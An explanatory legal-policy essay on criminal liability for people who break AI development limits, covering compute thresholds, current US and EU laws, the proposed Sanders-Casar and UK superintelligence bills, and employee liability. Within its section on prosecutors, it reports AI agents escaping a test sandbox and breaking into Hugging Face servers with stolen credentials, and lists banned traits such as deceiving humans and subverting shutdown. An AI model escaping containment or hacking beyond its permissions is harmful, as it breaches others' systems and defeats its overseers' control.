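# Individual Criminal Liability for Breaking AI Development Limits

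## What counts as a rogue AI developer, and what the law punishes now

Individual criminal liability means that a human being, and not only a company, can be prosecuted and punished. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026, including a United States bill and a British draft on artificial superintelligence (ASI), would extend it to people who break AI development limits. A development limit is any legal rule that forbids or caps some AI development, such as training above a set amount of computation or research towards ASI. ASI is AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could overpower human authorities.

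Most large companies would probably obey such a limit once it became law, since they have customers, investors and property to lose. The harder question concerns the developer who would not. Could the threat of prison stop a person, team or company determined to go on while the others hold back? A rogue developer, in this sense, knowingly or recklessly breaks a development limit that others obey. (News reports in 2026 mostly used "rogue" for AI systems that slipped out of their developers' control. A rogue developer is human.)

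The same threat reaches different violators very differently, and four situations need separating:

- A company's leadership defies the limit. The company has offices, bank accounts and a large staff, many of whom would have to know what was going on.
- A team hides the work from its employer while using the employer's computers. Management may then be the investigators' best ally, if it finds out.
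- A small independent group works with rented, borrowed or stolen resources. Few people could inform on it, and it owns little that a court could seize.
- A state protects a laboratory from other countries' courts, or runs the laboratory itself.

One of these can turn into another. For example, a defiant company might become a protected laboratory by moving to a country whose government welcomes it.

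### Why one violator can be enough

Many laws work tolerably well even when many people break them. A speed limit still saves lives if nine in ten drivers obey it. A limit on superintelligence may fail after a single violation, because the harm its supporters fear could come from one system and be irreversible.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the underlying problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several actors can each take a step alone, and each judges for itself whether the step would do good. If the step is harmful, most will see that and refrain. But it takes only one to act, so the outcome depends on whoever most overestimates the step's value. Adding more actors makes a large mistake more likely, even if all of them mean well.

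Suppose 20 laboratories could each cross a dangerous line, and each has a 95% chance of correctly judging that it should not. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all 20 refrain is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one crosses is about 64%. With five laboratories, it would be about 23%.

If a criminal penalty halved each laboratory's chance of crossing, from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that at least one of the 20 crosses would fall only to about 40%, even though most criminologists would call that penalty a great success. To bring the chance that at least one crosses down to 5%, the penalty would have to cut each laboratory's chance to roughly 0.26%, about a twentieth of its original level.

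The example overstates the risk in two ways. It treats laboratories' errors as independent, but laboratories read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. The more closely their judgments agree, the closer the combined risk comes to that of a single laboratory. The example also leaves out the chance that the authorities might still interrupt a long project after a developer crosses the line. But it understates the risk by assuming honest mistakes, since a developer who wants money or power may cross the line without misjudging the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that well-meaning actors defer to the group, and a law with penalties is one way to impose that deference on those who would not offer it.

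### How a compute threshold works

People need to be able to tell in advance whether they would break a limit. Nobody can reliably measure what a model will be able to do before it exists, so lawmakers have mostly relied on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, by running large amounts of text or other data through them. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the word fragments in the training data. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, and one with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26.

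The two thresholds most often found in law are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, a 2022 design, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to reach 10^26. A company doing this would be conspicuous, and a small group starting from nothing could not do it at present.

A developer might try to stay under a computation threshold by splitting the work into stages. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prevents this by adding the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) to that of the original run. It is harder to account for better methods, which let developers get the same ability from less computation and so make a fixed threshold more permissive every year. A threshold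 also offers no protection against a group that steals a finished model.

### Mental state, deterrence and incapacitation

A crime usually requires a guilty mental state, or *mens rea*, as well as a forbidden act. The mental state is what the accused intended, knew or disregarded. According to the legal forum Just Security, societies generally reserve criminal punishment for people who acted deliberately, with certain exceptions for inadvertence. An engineer who starts a training run aware that it will pass the legal threshold breaks the limit knowingly. A manager who lets the machines run for months and avoids asking how much computation they have used may be reckless, which means taking a serious and unjustified risk; statutes differ on whether the person must have been aware of it. A team that passes the threshold because its counting software failed, despite reasonable checks, may have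 no guilty mental state.

General deterrence uses the threat of punishment to discourage anyone who might offend, while specific deterrence discourages the punished person from offending again. Incapacitation removes the ability to offend, for instance through imprisonment or by taking away chips or the right to run a laboratory. If one completed violation could be catastrophic, specific deterrence does little good unless the police interrupt the first attempt. General deterrence has to work before the violation, on people no court has yet punished, and incapacitation depends on finding the project in time.

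### The laws on the books

None of the frontier AI laws passed so far makes training a model punishable by prison. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found four duties recurring across American state bills and international schemes. Developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. None of these duties limits what a developer may build. California's stricter SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer California, New York, Illinois or Michigan bills.

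California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which do not create a criminal record. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also imposes duties backed by monetary penalties. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

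New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the bill that rewrote it, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow its own safety framework. Penalizing the last of these comes closest to limiting what a developer may build, but the developer writes the framework itself.

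The Act does bar a large frontier developer from developing a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for going ahead without the filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share, so a full year would cost $365,000 in daily penalties. The duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The main penalty clause also names only large frontier developers, so a group with no revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations, ignore the Act's lesser duties and owe nothing under that clause.

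The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's access to the market. Such a fine could hurt a large company but would matter much less to a hidden team, whose employer would pay, or to a group with no turnover.

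So none of these four laws makes it a crime to train a frontier model, whatever its size. Such an offence may exist in another country, but none is publicly known. A developer can still commit other crimes in the process, such as stealing a model or smuggling chips.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, is the closest thing in Congress to a general criminal backstop. It relies mostly on civil penalties, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated such an order, or wilfully directed or induced a violation, could face up to ten years in prison. The legislation-tracking service LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September 2026 on its *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

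Under this design the crime is disobeying an order, and an order takes effect only when the government serves it on the developer. That could work well against a company whose leaders are openly defiant. The order would also bind other people who knew of it and joined the forbidden work, which might cover some members of a hidden team. The design does nothing about a project the government has not discovered.

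### Prosecutors and AI developers

Prosecutors can investigate an AI company without an AI statute. At least two have opened criminal cases under general law, but neither case concerns the decision to train a model.

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors had reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). The legal theory is that anyone who aids or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. The subpoena demanded organisation charts listing executives, directors and department heads on three dates. These would help prosecutors work out who was responsible for what, though the announcement names only the company as a suspect.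 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied any responsibility.

The French case targets individuals as well as companies. On 6 May 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) opened a judicial investigation into the social network X and asked the investigating judges to place three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, along with Elon Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino. Formal investigation comes before any trial. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images, fraudulent collection of personal data, sexual deepfakes, and denial of crimes against humanity with the help of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Some of these could apply to how a company gathers data for a model, but training a model is not among the offences listed. The US Justice Department told the French authorities it would not facilitate their efforts,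 according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

An incident in July 2026 came closer to the dangers that development limits address. OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reportedly used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California alleged in its complaint that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

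The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out that a person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. With an autonomous agent, the mental state is missing or at least very hard to prove. Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts expected any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, because no evidence showed that anyone had designed the models to hack other networks. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer whom Tucker interviewed, compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving the cage unlocked. His comparison is an argument about recklessness, which helps a prosecutor only where the offence covers reckless conduct.

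California's attorney general chose a civil suit, filed on 16 November 2026 under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would avoid the difficulty of proving a developer's mental state by not requiring that proof. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes strict liability, meaning that a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if no one was at fault, and "the model acted on its own" would be no defence. The proposal mentions no criminal penalties. It also applies only once a model has caused a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or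 $1 billion in property damage, so a developer who broke a development limit but had not yet hurt anyone would owe nothing under it.

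## What the proposed AI offences forbid

Several bills would make it a crime to build certain AI systems, and in places to do research that might lead to them, so that developers could be liable before a system hurts anyone. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the main American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the main British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament.

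The two texts define superintelligence differently, but most of what each one covers in practice falls under its rules on precursors. A precursor is a capability, resource or line of research that a law restricts because it could lead to superintelligence.

### The American bill

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence narrowed during September. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary issued with their announcement on 3 September, Sanders and Casar included any AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill introduced on 23 September covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. A prosecutor could plausibly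 argue that the best models of 2026 match people across a broad range of tasks, but it is harder to argue that they beat people in most domains. Whether they do depends on which people they are compared with, since a model may write better legal memos than the average adult but worse ones than a specialist.

A separate definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if people still outperform it at most tasks.

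The ban on precursors reaches much further down. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill as covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, with a list of six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five:

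- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders listed it among the banned abilities on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

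The choice of verbs affects who could be prosecuted. "Deploy" includes internal use, so a laboratory could not avoid liability by keeping its model off the market. "Fund" covers investors. "Possess" covers a group that steals a finished model and never trains anything, which a compute threshold would miss. Police who found such a model on a disk would have to show that it had one of the listed traits, but not who trained it or how many operations the training took. The same verb could also cover someone who had only downloaded a capable open model.

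Besides the bans, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. In principle, the pause would continue indefinitely if the government never finished staffing the department. After the pause, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

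The threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's and New York's. Under the assumptions used earlier, 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it in a little over three months. That is about seven million chip-hours, or some $17 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. A wealthy individual could pay that, so the limit begins to concern small groups with a rich backer as well as the large companies that a limit of 10^26 mostly concerns.

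Criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court said that criminal law generally treats people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. Unless the bill's wording changed that rule, a manager who had never considered whether a model could automate research might escape liability, but one who had read the test results and carried on would not.

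The maximum sentence would be 20 years "in some cases", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Under the sponsors' summary, the penalties would also apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans and the pause. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the summary called the corporate death penalty. Sanders and Casar compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because federal law sets a minimum of 25 years and a maximum of life for making a nuclear weapon without authority. The 20-year maximum matches the one for a lesser offence, helping the weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power.

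The bill has little chance of passing soon. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Roll Call reported that President Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" the day before the bill was introduced. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Casar has talked about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds. Casar thinks this narrower bill might attract some Republicans.

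Some people who favour regulation also object. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Marcus was responding to the 3 September announcement, which used the wider "match or exceed" definition.

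### The British bill

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do, not by comparison with human intelligence. Under clause 3, an AI system qualifies only if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its ability to neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A narrow system with this ability would qualify.

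Clauses 4 to 6 sort precursors into three groups and treat each differently:

- *Resources* are measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary must list computing capacity as one. Designated suppliers would have to keep records of who uses it and report on how they share it out. The draft sets no cap, so a training run of any size would be lawful in itself.
- *Skills* are abilities that indicate a system is getting close to superintelligence. Four are compulsory: cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. They count only where the system can exercise them with little or no real human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills, and failure to do so would carry a fine.
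- *Accelerants* are research objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The one compulsory entry is automated AI research and development, and pursuing it intentionally would be a crime under clause 14.

The central offence, in clause 7, has an intentional and a reckless form. A person commits the intentional form by engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Facilitation includes work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill and work that counts as an accelerant. A defendant could not argue in defence that they meant well, complied with a voluntary code, or did the work as a sideline to other research. Clause 9 separately forbids intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system. Under clause 10, an offender who continues the activity commits a further offence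 each day.

Clause 8 gives recklessness a wider meaning than English criminal law usually does. In *R v G* (2003) the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The judges held that a person is reckless about damaging property only if aware of the risk. Under ControlAI's clause, a developer could be reckless by failing to give the risk due consideration, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. Comparing the developer with a similarly expert person avoids some of the unfairness of judging a child by an adult's standard. The clause also stops executives who chose not to ask about a risk from using their ignorance as an easy excuse.

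The prosecution would also have to show a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, which clause 8 requires courts to presume in some cases. Suppose a laboratory trains a better programming assistant, and the new model is also much better at breaking into networks unaided, because finding a bug and exploiting one draw on similar knowledge. If that improvement is material, which elsewhere in the draft means that an expert would call it a meaningful increase, a court must presume the risk. The prosecution would still need to prove that the laboratory ignored the risk or unreasonably went ahead.

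Breaching the precautions the government prescribed at the time would be enough to establish recklessness, absent evidence to the contrary, if the breach was materially connected to the risk. The court would also have to consider any extra precautions, but those meant to manage a superintelligence's dangers rather than prevent its creation, such as an excellent containment system, would not count.

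An individual convicted under clause 7 or 9 could receive any prison term up to life, and clause 18 applies the same maximum to automated AI research. A researcher who lets agents improve a small model therefore faces the same maximum as one who sets out to overpower the state, and only the judge's discretion would make their sentences differ. Clause 17 requires the judge to consider the offender's role and seniority, steps taken to reduce the risk, and cooperation with the authorities. Companies could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine if the offence continued. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of relevant models, data, code and hardware, and normally their destruction. These orders may matter more than the sentence if copies of a dangerous model are still on the offender's machines.

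The draft has some errors. Clause 20 attaches the fine for ignoring precautions to clause 13(7), which covers the Home Secretary's duty to review an assessment, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence. Parliamentary lawyers could easily correct this, but a court might refuse to do so after an arrest. A bigger problem is that the bill may not pass, because bills from backbench MPs seldom become law unless the government supports them or at least gives them parliamentary time.

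### Neighbouring proposals

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would forbid trade in AI technology with China and joint AI research with Chinese organisations, whatever the system's abilities. Breaking these rules would be a crime only if done "willfully", which in American export cases generally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Prosecutors could easily prove this against a company that had publicly announced its defiance, but would find it hard to prove against a researcher who could credibly claim ignorance of the rule.

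Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493, filed in December 2025, would make it a crime to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide, give emotional support through open-ended conversation or act as a companion, among other things. As filed, the bill classed the offence as a Class A felony, for which Tennessee law allows 15 to 60 years in prison. Training a companion chatbot would therefore carry a higher maximum sentence than building a superintelligence would under the Sanders and Casar bill.

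The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has proposed a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text meant to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. Such a treaty binds governments, which would have to impose the penalties through their own laws, so the mental-state rules and sentences a developer faces could differ considerably between member countries.

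| Proposal | Forbidden act | Mental state | Maximum for an individual | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Developing or deploying superintelligence; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait; breaking the pause at 10^25 operations | Intent or recklessness | 20 years | Introduced September 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
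| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK), clause 7 | Activities that develop or facilitate superintelligence | Intent or recklessness, including failure to consider the risk | Life | Backbench MP's bill, introduced |
| The same bill, clause 14 | Automated AI research and development | Intent to do the activity | Life | As above |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Disobeying an order to suspend work on a model | Wilfulness | 10 years | In a House committee in September 2026 |
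| Decoupling Act (US) | AI trade or joint research with China | Wilfulness | 20 years | Introduced January 2025 |
| Senate Bill 1493 (Tennessee) | Training AI for companionship and other listed purposes | Knowledge | 60 years | Filed December 2025 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Development that the treaty restricts | Left to national law | Left to national law | Published proposal |

### One laboratory under each text

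Suppose a laboratory lets several hundred AI agents use 2,000 chips and instructs them only to make the next model cheaper to train. The agents think up experiments, run them and keep whatever works. A typical experiment uses 10^21 operations, which would take 100 H100 chips about seven hours. The human researchers read a summary every Friday.

No compute threshold would stop these experiments. Each uses 10,000 times less compute than the American bill's limit, and together they produce thousands of separate small models, so it would be hard to justify counting them as one system's training. Even if a court did, 2,000 chips would need almost five months to reach 10^25 operations. The pause would restrict the laboratory only if it then trained a full-sized model using what the agents had learned.

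The American ban on precursors would almost certainly apply. The agents can automate AI research, or at least a large part of it, and the laboratory possesses them and deploys them internally. Its leaders could hardly deny knowing about this capability, since they assigned the agents that work. Human supervision would not change this, because the ban depends on what the system can do. For the same reason, a laboratory that kept the agents switched off would still possess a forbidden system.

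Clause 6 of the British draft covers agents that act with "material autonomy". Agents do so if they determine or materially influence the objectives, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. Here the agents choose the designs, and people find out afterwards from the Friday summary. The laboratory's staff intend this arrangement, so it appears to fall under clause 14, even if they have never thought about superintelligence and only want to reduce the electricity bill.

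Requiring a researcher to approve each batch of experiments in advance would change nothing in San Francisco. In London, it might take the whole project outside clause 14, even if the researcher approved 400 proposals in ten minutes. ControlAI's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research does not. A laboratory that used this gap would still risk prosecution under clause 7 if the experiments produced a model with materially better hacking or manipulation skills. Prosecutors would then need tests of the model and an argument about risk, whereas clause 14 would have required little more than the laboratory's own records.

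The laboratory would commit a crime under Hawley's bill only if it shared the work with a Chinese organisation, and under Tennessee's bill only if the experiments trained an AI in one of the listed behaviours. The FRONTIER Act would not restrict the laboratory until the Secretary of Commerce served an order. No one could be convicted under MIRI's agreement alone.

### Too vague, or too broad?

Schlangen's article in Reason criticises the American bill as vague and too broad. The bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and people could argue at length about how much acceleration of research counts as "greatly". As for breadth, the sponsors themselves said in September that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw models that the leading laboratories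 already have.

American courts strike down a criminal law for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime posed a serious potential risk of injury, because judges had to estimate that risk for an imagined typical case. A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would alone be open to a similar challenge, since nobody knows what would lead to it. The list of six traits makes the ban much more definite.

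But some of the traits are broad enough that they could cover ordinary software. A poker program that bluffs is deceiving humans. For more than a decade, developers have used software that searches automatically for the best training settings, which automates a piece of AI research. Prosecutors would presumably ignore both, but the rule against vagueness exists roughly to prevent the law from relying on that kind of discretion. Courts worry less about vagueness when an offence requires the accused to have known that the conduct fell within the ban, so an offence that extends to recklessness would reassure them less.

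The complaint about breadth is harder to answer by redrafting. Congress can ban products that already exist, and the bill's supporters may well want it to. Yet Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. These aims can conflict because a model built to discover drugs can also be used to design poisons. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals altered a drug-discovery model, which normally steered away from toxic molecules, to select for them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

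A broad offence also weakens the threat of prosecution against a rogue developer. If every leading laboratory were in violation on the first day, either they would all have to delete their best models or prosecutors would have to choose which to charge, and a defendant could tell the jury that everyone else was doing the same.

A related objection applies to bans that describe a result instead of a measurable property, such as clause 3 of the British draft. A developer can't test whether a system could defeat the police and the army without coming close to attempting it, so neither the developer nor a prosecutor knows in advance which systems the ban covers. ControlAI partly addresses this by proposing to punish activities that lead towards such a system, even if it is never finished. A jury would still have to decide whether those activities were designed to produce, or risked producing,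 something that has never existed.

The usual reply is that a law can forbid measurable things that come earlier. The 1994 US assault weapons ban named particular models and listed physical features, rather than forbidding guns "suitable for massacres". It banned any semi-automatic rifle that had a detachable magazine and at least two of the listed features, such as a folding stock, a pistol grip or a bayonet mount. People could check a rifle against the list, but manufacturers could also remove a feature or two and go on selling very similar guns, which they did. Similarly, an AI developer could stop a training run at 9 × 10^24 operations to stay just under a limit of 10^25.

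ControlAI would counter such redesign by letting the government update the list of precursor skills. The Home Secretary could add skills, and could prescribe tests and thresholds as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a skill had materially improved. The government would also have to review its reasons for the precautions at least every six months and lay them before Parliament. These rules would keep pace with the technology better than a number fixed in a statute, but what they forbid in practice could change several times during one project, and developers could face life imprisonment for breaking them.

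### Choosing what to measure

A compute threshold is the clearest available limit, but it misses stolen models, more efficient methods and the agents' small experiments. It also catches large models that pose little danger, such as a video generator trained on an enormous amount of film.

Limits on capabilities reach those smaller and stolen systems, but a developer may discover that a model has a forbidden ability only after training it. By then, a precursor offence based on possession is already complete. If recklessness requires awareness, such a limit can also give a team that fears prosecution a reason to test its models badly or not at all. The British draft largely prevents this by treating failure to consider the risk as a form of recklessness and by directing courts to look at ignored warnings and test results. An American prosecutor using the ordinary meaning of recklessness would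 need emails or a colleague's testimony to show that the defendant was aware of the risk.

A ban on an activity, such as letting agents run AI research, avoids most of these problems. People generally know whether they have let a machine choose the experiments, so the mental state is comparatively easy to prove. The ban doesn't cover research that humans direct themselves, however dangerous the result, and it can miss research that they approve without reading. Most of the evidence is also in logs that the developer controls, and from the outside, a data centre running forbidden experiments looks much like one serving ordinary customers.

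## Which people in an organisation could be charged

Both the American and the British bills would punish a company and its people for the same violation. The economic case for punishing staff as well is that an employer can do little to punish them itself, even when the threat of dissolution or a fine of 10% of turnover gives its owners good reason to keep them in line.

### What an employer can take away

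A company can dismiss an engineer, but a good engineer soon finds another job. If the company sues, it will recover only the assets that the engineer has and it can find. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argued in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that the state can take more, because it can jail people who do not pay their fines, and people facing jail will borrow from friends and relatives to pay.

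In their numerical example, an employee can take care at a personal cost of $2,000, which lowers the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%. This reduces the expected harm by $15,000, far more than the care costs. The employer's harshest penalty is to withhold the year's pay, about $32,000. Care makes the employee three percentage points less likely to lose that pay, which is worth only about $970, so the employee doesn't take care. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, care becomes worth about $4,000 to the employee, so the employee takes it.

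The employer also gains. It has to pay higher wages to people who risk a fine, but accidents become rarer, so its total cost for the employee's yearly output falls from $50,000 to at most $38,000. By the same logic, a laboratory that intends to obey a development limit should welcome a law that threatens its staff with punishment, because the threat would help it control a team tempted to work in secret.

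The model assumes that the employer wants to prevent the harm, so it fits a defiant company badly. Leaders who want the violation will pay bonuses for it and reimburse any fines. But they cannot serve a prison sentence for a researcher, which is a strong reason to prefer prison to fines in this case.

Polinsky and Shavell would add prison where even the largest collectable fine is too small to deter, and would punish only employees who fall below a set standard of care. If courts never made mistakes, employees would meet the standard to avoid prison, and no one would be imprisoned. But people who fear a mistaken verdict may take excessive precautions or avoid worthwhile work.

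Working in a team further weakens the incentive to take care, because each member may expect someone else to get the blame. In the example, an employee needs to have about $67,000 at stake before taking care is worthwhile. An employee who expected to be blamed for only one accident in four would need about $267,000 at stake.

Increasing the company's penalty may not help. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties can discourage monitoring for misconduct within professional firms such as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction. The American bill's forced dissolution could similarly discourage monitoring at a laboratory, because a compliance officer who recorded a violation might be creating the evidence used to close the company.

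### Harm that no one could pay for

Fines are also limited by what the defendant owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment proof. The same applies to companies. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. If the chance of a $2 billion accident were 1%, the expected harm would be $20 million, but the company would expect to lose only $1 million.

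No developer could pay for the full harm that a limit on superintelligence is meant to prevent. Polinsky and Shavell assumed in 1993 that few chief executives were worth several million dollars. Some AI founders are now billionaires, so a fine can take more from them than it could from most executives then, but still far less than a catastrophe would cost.

Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets and direct safety regulation. A rogue developer could ignore these, since they depend on the developer buying a policy, proving its wealth or following the rules. Shavell also considered criminal punishment, which does not need offenders' cooperation once the police have found them, but cautioned that it is expensive for society to impose. Prison sentences also have an upper limit, so an offender who already faces life in prison has little more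 to lose by doing something worse.

### Routes to a conviction

The simplest basis for a charge is direct commission, where the accused personally did what the law forbids. A large training run can be hard to attribute to one person, because one employee writes the code, another approves the budget and a third starts the machines.

Conspiracy law makes it a crime to agree to commit an offence, so the police can intervene before any chips are switched on. The general US federal conspiracy law requires at least one step towards carrying out the plan, and its maximum sentence for serious offences is five years, far below the 20 years in the American bill. In England, the maximum for conspiracy generally matches that of the planned crime, which here could be life imprisonment.

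People who help with a crime can be charged with it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that English law can treat someone who encourages or assists a crime as if they had committed it themselves, provided they intended to help and knew the facts that made the act criminal. The help can be slight. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal accepted that it may be enough for a husband to reply "oh goody" when another man says he will kill the husband's wife. American federal law also punishes helpers as principals, but in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court required that they know what the crime involves early enough to walk away.

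All three routes normally require the accused to have had some part in the plan or the act, but the American responsible-corporate-officer doctrine lets a court convict a manager for failing to prevent a violation. The US Supreme Court set it out in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the president of a company that sold mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The food and drug law of the time did not require awareness of wrongdoing, and the Court held that the law could make a person criminally liable who was "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

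The US Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration warned him by letter about insanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found rodents in Acme's Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and again in 1972 after some improvement. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but admitted that largely the same people were responsible for it in both cities. The Court upheld his conviction because officers with the necessary authority must look for violations and put measures in place to prevent them. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation could raise that as a defence.

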